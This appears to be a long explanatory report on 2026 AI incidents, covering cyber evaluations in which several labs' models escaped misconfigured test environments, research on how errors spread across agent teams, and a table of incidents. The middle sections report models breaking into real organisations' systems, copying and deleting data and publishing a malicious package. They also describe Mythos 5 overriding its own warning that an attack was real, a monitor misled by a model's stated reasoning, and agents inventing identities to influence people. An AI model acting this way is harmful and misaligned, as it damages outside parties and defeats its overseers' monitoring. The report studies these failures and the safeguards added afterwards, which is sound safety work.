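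This accident fits Perrow's theory better than most of the AI incidents. The defect, the missing capacity, the failover and the busy hour were each manageable alone, but the automatic rerouting left little time to understand how they interacted. The accident also supports Sagan's point that backups can do harm, as does an outage the next day at Workday, which runs payroll and staff records for other companies. Hochstein reports that services in Workday's disaster recovery site, which takes over if the main one fails, unexpectedly wrote to the live databases and made the data inconsistent.

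The Federal Aviation Administration halted flight departures across the United States on 13 November after a failure that it initially traced to excess data traffic destabilising old telecommunications equipment. Its head, Bryan Bedford, said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related".

### What it takes to blame AI

Smith ruled out AI in Microsoft's outage, and the company's report describes an old defect and a shortage of servers. Without that report, the outage would look like strong evidence for the patch theory. It happened in the middle of the rush, at a company that fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, and it took down Copilot, an AI product. Smith also said the July software had "interacted with a new update", though RadarOnline, which quotes him, doesn't say what the update was for. JPMorgan and Apple have not published findings as detailed as Microsoft's, so a fault in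 an update that week is weak evidence about what the update was for.

It is more useful to ask what would have happened without the AI. At Meta, the wrong answer would not have been on the forum, so the AI was a necessary part of that incident. At Amazon, the engineer might have read the same outdated page and made the same mistake, or might have noticed its age. The NSA's PHP would still have had flaws, but the agency might have heard about them later and patched them more calmly. Going by Microsoft's findings, its servers would have failed anyway.

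The word "AI" in a headline can refer to any of these. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, describes people overwhelming their own systems with updates, which is much less than the title suggests. A congressional official quoted in the article explained that organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for".

Organisations also have reasons to prefer one explanation over another. Meta and Amazon, which both build AI tools, stressed the role of the person who followed the AI's advice. A bank or agency looks more responsible if its outage came from urgent repairs to keep out AI-assisted hackers than if it came from an ordinary bug. These explanations may still be true, but the incentives are a reason to check the underlying records. The banks' records would have to show whether the failed update closed a security flaw,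 who or what had found the flaw, and which tests the staff skipped. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, Gould's agency, can ask JPMorgan for its records, but the Cyber Safety Review Board, the federal panel that used to publish such findings, has no members.

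## Security tests of 2026 that reached real organisations

AI models that find security flaws for engineers to repair can also exploit them, so AI companies measure this ability before they release a model. In a *cyber evaluation*, testers tell a model to attack mock targets inside a closed environment. The usual format is "capture the flag", in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on a private network to fetch hidden text. The testers don't prescribe a method, and they leave out the filters that stop customers from using the released product for attacks, because they want to know what the model can do without them. The closed environment is therefore the main protection for everyone outside the test.

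On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its test environments had been open to the internet and that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The company had started investigating a week earlier, after OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had attacked Hugging Face. Most of what is known comes from two Anthropic documents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a longer assessment published on 9 September, which adds a fourth case and withdraws part of the July explanation.

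### A prompt that described the wrong network

Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, built the environments in which all four cases occurred. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. In fact the machines could reach the public internet, and neither company knew this until Anthropic's review in July. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, without saying which one should have closed the connection. Irregular calls the access unintentional in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, but adds that a realistic test sometimes needs the internet because real attackers use it. It also plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers. This suggests that the two companies understood the test differently, like the contractors and soldiers at Dhahran.

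The mistake weakened two protections. The testers thought the network was sealed, so they had little reason to watch for outside connections. The models' instructions contained the same error, which gave the models a reason to treat any system they reached as part of the test. Realistic targets are normal in these tests, and the prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag.

In three of the four cases something else was wrong with the test as well.

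| Model | Other fault in the test | How the model explained the outside systems | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 (January) | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Part of the exercise | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's personal information |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one | Real, but included in the exercise | Got into a live database, copied users' data and deleted an account |
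| Mythos 5 | None known | Simulated | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then got into a security company's database |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company's name | Broke into a company's systems and downloaded files |

The January case began with a small error. The model gave its target a network address that clashed with another machine's, which made the target unreachable. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end the run, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured it. The model tried seven more times. Between attempts, it looked for other machines that might hold the flag and attacked one that belonged to a stranger.

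In July Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 case the most damaging, because the database held several hundred rows of a real company's data. The Mythos 5 package was public for about an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware, but anyone else who installed the package during that hour would have run the same code.

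### Why it lasted for months

Anthropic found three of the cases within a day of starting to look. Nobody had a reason to look before then, and the two victims Anthropic had made contact with by 30 July had not noticed anything themselves.

Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only reviewed a sample of the transcripts afterwards, with automated tools. The July review covered 141,006 runs, six of which involved attacks on real organisations. A company that checked a random 1 percent of those runs would have about a 6 percent chance of picking at least one of the six.

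Reading more transcripts would not have been enough, because the log of a hacking test is meant to be full of attacks. Irregular explains that ordinary monitoring software flags most of what a model does in such a test, including everything it is supposed to do. The attacks on outside organisations also tended to come late, after hundreds of turns, and in Anthropic's cases the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

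A model's own explanations could mislead a monitor too. Anthropic later replayed the Mythos 5 run through a monitor that uses another Claude model to look for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that everything around it was simulated. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

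The July review missed the January attack because Anthropic had used an AI agent to pick out the runs that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a set that included the attack. Staff found the set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and nothing else as severe.

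### Meta, Google and the same contractor

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had made changes to the other company's internal systems. A spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* attributed the model's internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Meta did not name the victim, and NPR's reporter called the statement "very brief and vague" in Huo (2026), *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. The statement does not include what the model had been told or whether it noticed that its target was real.

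In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular, according to an article quoted by Willison (2026).

In mid-August, Irregular attributed the same error at three laboratories to one issue in one test scenario, which it said accounted for all the disclosures up to then. Its engineers had invented a company name that matched a real but little-known web domain. They normally check for such matches but missed this one. Models from several customers then mistook the real site for the mock one in a small fraction of runs. Reusing the scenario spread the fault to every laboratory that ran it, much as Cloudflare's feature file spread to every server.

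The explanation accounts for only part of the record. Anthropic writes that its July cases came from different fictional scenarios, and only one of them involved a matching name, so the open connection must have affected more than one scenario. Irregular wrote that it had waited until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, but Google's confirmation came more than a month later and concerned three companies. In August, Irregular either did not yet know about Google's case or did not count it as part of the same issue.

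The laboratories were partly responsible, because any of them could have checked whether the environment was sealed before running a model in it. Meta blamed Irregular alone in its statement, whereas Anthropic chose to handle the repairs as if it were responsible. Anthropic also found misconfigured environments among its internal tests, and its models had made use of them, though without harming anyone outside the company. Firing the contractor would therefore not have removed this kind of fault. METR, which runs its own tests, reported at the end of August that a scan had found no sign of agents hacking third parties in them (METR, 2026). This is mildly reassuring, but the scan was preliminary, and METR's tests may seldom ask a model to attack anything.

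Irregular's working conditions probably contributed. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least several thousand simulations on a new model. With so many runs, an event that happens in fewer than one in 10,000 is still likely to happen eventually. The tests also reward persistence, because a model that gives up at an obstacle scores badly. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that some security specialists criticised the companies for failing to design their closed environments securely.

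### A hole in the wall, or a fault in judgement

In July Anthropic judged the cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The models had received false information and did the task they were given. Most press accounts agreed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, for example, stresses that no model had decided to break out. Irregular added that the site with the matching name lacked common protections, so most leading models would have found it easy to attack, and that the episode is weak evidence about any particular one.

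By September Anthropic had changed its mind and admitted that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Its researchers had since restarted the models from points in the recorded runs, sometimes with altered evidence, and counted what the models did next.

Mythos 5 had the worst result. Fresh copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence from the run separately, judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly stated in its reasoning that the evidence was real at about 1 percent of its actions. Early on, it wrote that publishing its package on the real registry would be a real attack and "not okay", but then concluded that the registry was simulated, partly on the grounds that the computers showed the year as 2026.

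Stronger evidence that the internet was real changed what the model wrote much more than what it did. At the point where it settled on its plan, hints raised the share of restarts in which it mentioned this possibility from about 11 to 88 percent, but it acted outside the test environment in roughly 45 percent of restarts with or without them. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by that route, but in 22 percent of restarts it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

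A reminder to stay within the task's limits became less effective as the model took more turns. The model stopped in 90 percent of restarts when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40 percent when it had taken three more turns since reading it.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that the site and its users were real, but mistook the matching name and the open connection for permission. A record showing that the company had existed for years made no difference, because the model had already accepted that the company was real. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the share of restarts in which the model touched the site from about 69 to 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. A one-sentence prohibition in the original prompt might have been enough to keep this model off the site.

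In July, Anthropic had cited the internal research model as an encouraging example because it stopped on its own when it recognised a real company. When researchers restarted it from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. But when told it could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target, so some of the pressure to keep attacking had come from the test.

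Anthropic lists weaknesses in these experiments, including that Claude models did much of the grading and that each restart began from a run that had already gone wrong. The company also built a simulated version of the broken test and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer models. However, the software running the simulation tries to draw out bad behaviour, and models that conclude they are in a simulation are correct in this version of the test.

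Other evidence for a fault in judgement comes from a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave agents internet access. AISI reported 19 unapproved actions by agents using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. According to ComplexDiscovery, the most serious involved Mythos 5, which made up identities and tried to influence people who maintain open-source software. The attempts failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), groups this case with the other recent incidents because in each a model acted on real systems without anyone's specific authorisation.

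A sealed network would have prevented all of the harm in Anthropic's four cases, but the isolation mistake does not explain why Mythos 5 convinced itself that its own correct warning was wrong. In a sealed network, Mythos 5 would presumably have reasoned just as badly, and Anthropic would probably not have found out, since its tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic looked for a cause in the model's training and found no definitive one.

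### Paused tests and new rules

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It restarted the internal ones after a short pause and later let outside testers resume theirs under new rules. It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) compares this pause with a similar step at OpenAI. By 31 August most of Anthropic's paused training had resumed, though some environments still needed human review.

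Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has added software that checks what a model is about to do during a test. If the model tries to leave the environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models without the usual filters to follow a set of practices. The environment should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. They should first let the model try to break out, under close supervision. They should also confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its target tends to look for another one.

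Boundaries should also be worded as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the network, the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat whatever it sees as fake, while the instruction still applies.

Anthropic has added a broken capture-the-flag task to its pre-release tests. It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. Irregular disabled the scenario with the matching name and formed a team to question its assumptions about containment. It also plans to recheck its fictional names before each run, because somebody may register a matching domain after the engineers choose a name.

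## Experiments on how errors grow or shrink across steps and agents

In Anthropic's security tests, the attacks on real organisations tended to come late, after hundreds of turns. A long task gives a model many chances to make a mistake, and an unnoticed mistake becomes a *compounding error*, one that later steps build on. Companies also give long tasks to teams of agents that read one another's messages, so one agent can build on another's mistake. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how errors grow or shrink in both situations, and some of the results seem to contradict each other.

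### The arithmetic

Suppose a task has n steps, each of which succeeds with probability p. If the steps are independent, so that a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, the chance that every step succeeds is pⁿ.

| Steps | 1 error in 100 steps | 1 error in 1,000 steps | 1 error in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

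A model that gets 99 percent of its steps right finishes a 100-step task without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. If a check catches and corrects nine errors in ten, the error rate drops to one in 1,000 and the chance of finishing without a mistake rises to about 90 percent. That chance depends on the expected number of errors, which is the number of steps times the error rate. With one expected error, it is about 37 percent whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

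Similar arithmetic applies to agents that work side by side. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that when n agents each do a separate part of a job and any wrong part spoils the result, the team fails at most n times as often as a single agent. Ten agents that each fail 1 percent of the time will spoil about 9.6 percent of jobs, and a checker that caught nine errors in ten would cut that to about 1 percent.

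Unlike in this model, many errors in real tasks do no harm, and agents can recover from others. Anthropic found that Claude usually fixes a syntax error once the program fails to run. But this recovery depends on a sign that something went wrong, so a wrong figure that looks plausible stays in the work.

Errors also come in clusters. Suppose a model misunderstands one task in ten and gets a tenth of the steps in that task wrong, but does the other nine perfectly. Its average error rate is still 1 percent, but it completes 90 percent of its 100-step tasks without a mistake, not the 37 percent the formula predicts. When errors cluster, the formula underestimates how often a single worker succeeds, but it can greatly overestimate how much a checker helps. A checker that catches nine errors in ten on average may catch none of a particular worker's errors, especially if both are copies of the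 same model reading the same documents. OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o had that weakness because it measured much the same approval that had helped to train the model.

### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how errors accumulate over many steps. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Language models that write out the whole solution themselves usually succeed with up to five or six disks and fail almost every time with more.

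Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for each move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Only the move and the position passed to the next call, so muddled reasoning in one call could not carry over to the next.

For each move the system collected answers until one answer had three more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

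1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

A model that is wrong once in 1,000 moves would make about 1,050 mistakes in the whole puzzle without voting. The formula shows how much each extra vote helps.

| Lead required | Expected mistakes in 1,048,575 moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | About 1,050 | Practically none |
| 2 | About 1 | 35% |
| 3 | About 0.001 | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. By this formula, a billion moves would need a lead of four. But the steps have to be small, because two long answers seldom match exactly. If the same model wrote 10,000 moves per call, the expected cost would be about 22,000 times higher.

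The system solved the puzzle without a single wrong move, using OpenAI's small, cheap gpt-4.1-mini model. The run also showed that errors were not fully independent. If they had been random, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues counted many more such moves when the software accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused. The researchers therefore discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format and asked again, which reduced these repeated errors but did not eliminate them. One move took 18 rounds of voting. A trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves had not revealed the problem, because no move went wrong in both of two runs. A sample of that size is too small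 to reveal a handful of difficult moves in a million.

This puzzle suits voting unusually well. A short program can solve it, every position has one correct next move, and software can compare two answers exactly. The prompt also contained the correct strategy, because the experiment was meant to test whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can find one. Voting corrects rare, scattered mistakes, but if the strategy in the prompt had been wrong, every voter would have followed it and agreed on the same wrong moves.

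### How a team comes to believe something false

Agents in a team usually see each other's work, unlike the separate calls that answered the same question in the puzzle. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a single false statement through such teams and described its spread much as epidemiologists describe an infection.

Their model gives each agent i a probability sᵢ that it currently relies on the falsehood. In every round, an agent that believes it may drop it, with probability δ. An agent that doesn't believe it may pick it up from any believer whose messages it reads, with probability β for each. The equation for the next round is

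sᵢ(next) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − ∏(1 − β × sⱼ)]

where the product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one colleague convinces it. When Xie and colleagues fitted the equation to teams in which messages go to everyone, they got β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. Put those values into an imaginary team of five in which one agent starts with the falsehood. The expected number of believers goes from 1 to about 2.5 after one round, then 3.9, then 4.6.

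At the beginning, while few agents believe the falsehood, it grows if

β × ρ > δ

Here ρ, the spectral radius, measures how densely the team is connected. In a team where everyone reads everyone else, it equals the number of colleagues each agent has. For the team of five, β × ρ is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, far above 0.025.

The condition has limited use. The fitted values of δ for different arrangements lay between 0 and 0.025, meaning that agents hardly ever dropped a falsehood they had adopted, so almost any team whose messages circulate would meet it. The condition also makes the wrong prediction for a simple chain if taken literally. If no message goes back up the chain, ρ is zero and the falsehood should never grow, but it reached 92 percent of the agents in the fitted chain. Xie and colleagues call their risk indicator a heuristic and warn against using it to predict risk in practice.

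Xie and colleagues tested how an error spreads through teams of agents built with six widely used software frameworks. In the instructions of the agent that starts the work, they placed one outdated but plausible notice about a data source that had supposedly moved. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including agents whose job was to review the others' work. Where a supervisor distributed the work, the falsehood reached everyone as soon as the supervisor accepted it. When it started with a subordinate instead, it reached only 10 percent of the team in one framework and 16 percent in another.

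False claims reached the finished product far more often when they seemed to come from an authority. When the researchers inserted a false claim into an ordinary message with no disguise, it almost never got through, except in one setting, where it did so 47 percent of the time. When they presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it got through 85 to 100 percent of the time in most settings. A notice in an agent's own instructions already has authority, so it needs no disguise.

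#### A filter on messages

Xie and colleagues then built a filter between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts them, the filter returns the message to its sender with the evidence and asks for a correction. The filter treats all other claims as uncertain. In its fastest mode it passes them on with a warning, and in its strictest mode it checks each one against a store of reference knowledge.

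The table gives averages over three frameworks, with both plain and disguised falsehoods.

| Protection | Final product free of the falsehood | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| An existing tool that checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| New filter, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| New filter, middle mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
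| New filter, strictest mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Self-review did badly. This fits the point about clustered errors, since an agent checks its message with the same mistaken beliefs that produced it. The tool that checked whole messages kept the falsehood out mostly by preventing the team from finishing. The new filter avoids this problem because it can remove one claim and let the rest of the message through.

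The averages obscure some weak results. In its fastest mode, the filter protected one framework only 58 percent of the time against a falsehood presented as company policy. The researchers also supplied the reference knowledge themselves, an advantage that a company with outdated reference pages would not have.

The filter helped very little when it could still detect errors but no longer block messages, with everything else unchanged. The final product was free of the falsehood in only 3.1 percent of runs, compared with 2.2 percent with no filter. This version also used more tokens than any other in the comparison.

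### A chain whose errors shrank

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Hallucination Cascade*. They gave questions on ten subjects, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire, to chains of two or three language models. Each model after the first saw the question and all the earlier answers, and wrote an improved version. They split every answer into single claims and scored each from 0 to 1 for lack of factual support, using a list of reference facts and a language model's judgment.

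Across 250 chains of three models, the average score fell by about a third, from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last. In chains of two, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. The scores would have risen if errors had compounded.

Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell slightly over the same three steps, from 0.789 to 0.769. Changes in the individual claims explain how both could fall.

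| What the next model did with a claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected it | 35.2% |
| Left the error in place | 21.3% |
| Weakened the error | 19.4% |
| Deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| Made the error worse | 7.3% |
| "Overcorrected" a true claim | 3.8% |
| Changed its meaning in some other way | 1.6% |

Much of the improvement is real, since the models corrected or weakened errors far more often than they made them worse. But the scoring treats a claim as unsupported if it has no close match among the reference facts, so a model that deletes a true but unlisted detail improves the score and leaves the reader with less information. A single model that could look up documents scored worse than the chain, at 0.352, but had the highest accuracy of the methods compared, at 0.815.

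The order of the models may also inflate the result. In the main experiment, the average for Meta's LLaMA-3-70B matches the average for last place in the three-model chains to six decimal places, and the average for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 likewise matches the average for first place. So GPT-5.3 evidently always went first and LLaMA last, and some of the decline may be due to the difference between the two models.

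Jamshidi and colleagues also varied the order of the models, which helps to separate the two explanations. The final score was 0.263 or 0.271 when LLaMA came last, and 0.326 or 0.338 when GPT-5.3 came last. GPT-5.3 had averaged 0.418 when it went first, so it scored 0.08 to 0.09 lower after reading two earlier answers. That is a little more than half of the total decline of 0.15. The chain did reduce unsupported claims, but by less than the total decline.

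### One agent's copy or everybody's

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, found both a large and a small effect in the same set of experiments. They had teams of agents answer questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles. The teams were organized in six ways, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy. The researchers introduced the same kind of error into the shared material, giving the faulty version either to every agent that read the material or to just one.

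When the error was in the shared material, the teams' accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When one agent had the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

An invented example shows why the difference is so large. Three agents work in a chain, and each one's answer contains half of any error in its documents plus half of any error in the previous agent's message. The original error has size 1.

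| Who has the faulty documents | Error after agent 1 | After agent 2 | After agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 only | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| All three | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

In both cases, each agent halves the error it receives. With one faulty copy, the error shrinks along the chain. With three, each agent adds the error again, by more than it removes, and the final error is seven times as large as with one.

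Yu and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this table. They compare runs with and without an error, measure how strongly each agent's output changes when its input does, and combine the results along the path that messages take. This lets them predict which arrangements are most sensitive to errors without looking at the final answers. The rank correlation between predicted and measured sensitivity (1 means the two orders are identical) was 0.83 to 0.85 for the three models they tested. It was 0.36 to 0.58 for a simpler method that went straight from the original error to the final answer.

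The method predicts the ranking much better than the size of the effect. Its average error in predicting the size was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. The predictions rely on a language model to judge how much an answer has changed. Yu and colleagues tested that judge carefully, but they note that the test does not validate the older measurements behind their main predictions.

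The way agents were connected affected how much accuracy a team lost, even when the model and the error were the same. The oldest of the three models was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. When the shared material was faulty, its accuracy fell from 38 to 8 percent in a fully connected team, but only from 34 to 28 percent in a team that passed its work round in a feedback loop. The largest model started with the highest accuracy in every arrangement, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 percentage points.

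Yu and colleagues also used the method to find which agent had caused a failure. An agent that receives bad work usually produces bad work, so the agent with the worst-looking output may not be the cause. Cloudflare's engineers had a similar problem when the first symptom of their outage appeared in a storage service that was failing because of a fault elsewhere. The method subtracts the damage that each agent could have inherited from others. It found a deliberately disabled agent 77 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for picking the agent with the largest local change.

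### What reconciles the results

The experiments disagree much less once we ask what the later agents could have compared the error with.

| Experiment | Where the error began | What later agents could compare it with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, planted notice | The instructions of the first agent | Almost nothing, since it concerned the project's own data | Every agent relied on it in five of six frameworks |
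| Xie and colleagues, undisguised claim | A message | The task they had been given | It rarely reached the final product |
| Yu and colleagues, shared error | Documents that all agents read | Only what the model already knew | Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points |
| Yu and colleagues, single error | One agent's copy | Correct copies held by other agents | Accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | The first model's own answer | General knowledge in the other models | The score for unsupported claims fell by a third |

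A language model can correct another model's mistake about photosynthesis because its training covers the subject well, but its training can't tell it whether a company moved a data source last month. The outdated page on Amazon's internal wiki and the statement in Anthropic's prompts that the models had no internet access were errors of the second kind, and no agent had a correct version to compare either with.

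The tasks differ as well. Jamshidi and colleagues asked each model to improve an answer, which encourages it to look for mistakes. The agents that Xie and colleagues studied had jobs such as designing or testing a program, and people with such jobs usually take earlier decisions as given. Finally, the measurements differ. An agent can repeat a falsehood without spoiling the final product, and an answer can lose true claims even as its score for unsupported claims falls.

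This explanation is plausible but unproven, because it comes from comparing separate studies that differ in many other ways. A direct test would plant two errors in the same team, one that the models could recognise from general knowledge and one that they could not, and keep everything else the same.

### Does a coordinator help?

Many companies put one agent in charge of the others to check their work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has the best-known figures on how much this helps. Agents that worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, while agents under a coordinator amplified them 4.4 times.

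The experiment compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and design. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, office work, programming and a planning game based on Minecraft. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. In teams whose agents worked separately, a final step joined their answers without comparing them, so nothing in the design could catch an error.

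Kim and colleagues define the figure of 17.2 as the extra computing work that arises from failures of coordination, which they estimate from the text the agents produced. It does not mean that such teams failed 17 times as often. The ratio of failed tasks, which the paper also reports, is only about 1.1 to 1.3. On the four non-programming benchmarks, the single agent already failed 53 percent of the tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often.

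| | Single agent | Separate agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, average of four benchmarks | 46.6% | 37.0% | About 46% |
| Failures compared with the single agent | 1 | 1.18 | About 1 |
| Amplification in Kim and colleagues' other sense | 1 | 17.2 | 4.4 |

By this count, a coordinator prevents the harm from uncoordinated teamwork and on average returns the team to the level of a single agent, but the team uses nearly four times as many tokens. When Kim and colleagues tried to predict performance from several measurements at once, the amplification figure did not improve the prediction by more than chance could explain.

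*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites 17.2 and 4.4 next to its rule that a team of n agents fails at most n times as often as one agent. This is misleading, because the figures measure a different quantity with the same name. The teams that Kim and colleagues studied had at most four agents, so the figures would break the rule if they were ratios of failure rates.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On financial analysis, where agents can study revenue, costs and the market separately, a team with a coordinator solved 63 percent of tasks and a single agent solved 35 percent. In the planning game, where every step depends on the one before, all four kinds of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished in three turns. A coordinated team gave the recipe and the inventory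 to two extra agents, although neither job needed doing. On a set of command-line tasks, the coordinated team solved 28 percent, compared with 35 percent for separate agents and 34 percent for a single agent.

Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. If this holds for stronger models, adding agents will bring less and less benefit, but each added agent can still introduce errors. The 45 percent estimate is rough because the statistical model explains only about 37 percent of the variation in performance on combinations it had not seen.

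### Older models and artificial errors

The models in these experiments are weak by the standards of late 2026. Kim and colleagues' strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately chose a small model. Yu and colleagues used three Qwen models, and in some arrangements teams of these models answered fewer than four in ten questions correctly even without an added error. Jamshidi and colleagues combined GPT-5.3 with two considerably older models. The most recent model in the five experiments is GPT-5.6, from July 2026, which Yu and colleagues used only to check their judge.

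The specific numbers, such as the probability that an agent picks up a falsehood, therefore probably do not carry over to other models and set-ups. The advantage of an error that every agent shares is likely to last longer, because the agents have nothing to compare the error with. A better model can reason better about a false document, but it has no additional true documents to check it against.

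Researchers also planted most of the errors, choosing when and where each one appeared. This is a sensible way to follow one error through a team, but it shows little about how often errors arise on their own. Many of the tasks have a single correct answer, while in ordinary office work an error may go unnoticed because nobody knows the answer.

The closest evidence for newer models concerns a single agent in a broken environment. In Anthropic's simulation of its faulty security test, the error was in the model's instructions, so it carried the operator's authority. Opus 5, released in July 2026, caused severe harm because of this error much less often than the older Mythos 5, but still did so in almost a third of the runs.

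## Which safeguards would have stopped these incidents

Newer models make fewer severe mistakes but still make some, so preventing incidents depends heavily on safeguards that stop a mistake before it affects the outside world. The table compares the main incidents, and "not published" marks details the companies have not released.

| Incident | Trigger | Latent condition | How the fault spread | Time until noticed | What ended it |
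|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | Software that discarded an object's history when its label changed | Wrong label, wrong prediction, late braking | 1.2 seconds before impact | The crash |
| Cruise, 2023 | Another car threw a woman into the lane | A rule to pull over after side collisions | Wrong point of impact, wrong manoeuvre | About six hours, for Cruise's engineers | A wheel monitor, after 8.8 seconds |
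| GPT-4o, April 2025 | A new mix of reward signals | No release test for sycophancy | One model answered every user | Two to three days | Return to the older model |
| Grok, July 2025 | A code update | Retired instructions left in the code | Public replies that users built on | Less than 16 hours | xAI disabled the bot |
| Claude, August 2025 | Three changes to the servers | A compiler bug behind a workaround | Poor answers to a minority of requests | Weeks | Corrected routing, withdrawn code |
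| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A permissions change | A query with a missing filter | A bad file on every server | 3 minutes | An older file, after three hours |
| Kiro, December 2025 | The agent's choice of command, by the Financial Times' account | A role with too many permissions | One command | Not published | Not published |
| Waymo, December 2025 | A power cut | A confirmation process set up for a smaller fleet | Requests piled up with remote staff | Not published | Waymo withdrew the cars |
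| Meta, March 2026 | A wrong answer on a forum | Staff could open sensitive data to many people | An employee followed the answer | Less than two hours | Not published |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Login details that did not match | A token with full access in a readable file | One command removed a disk and its backups | Within 10 minutes | An off-site copy, after two days |
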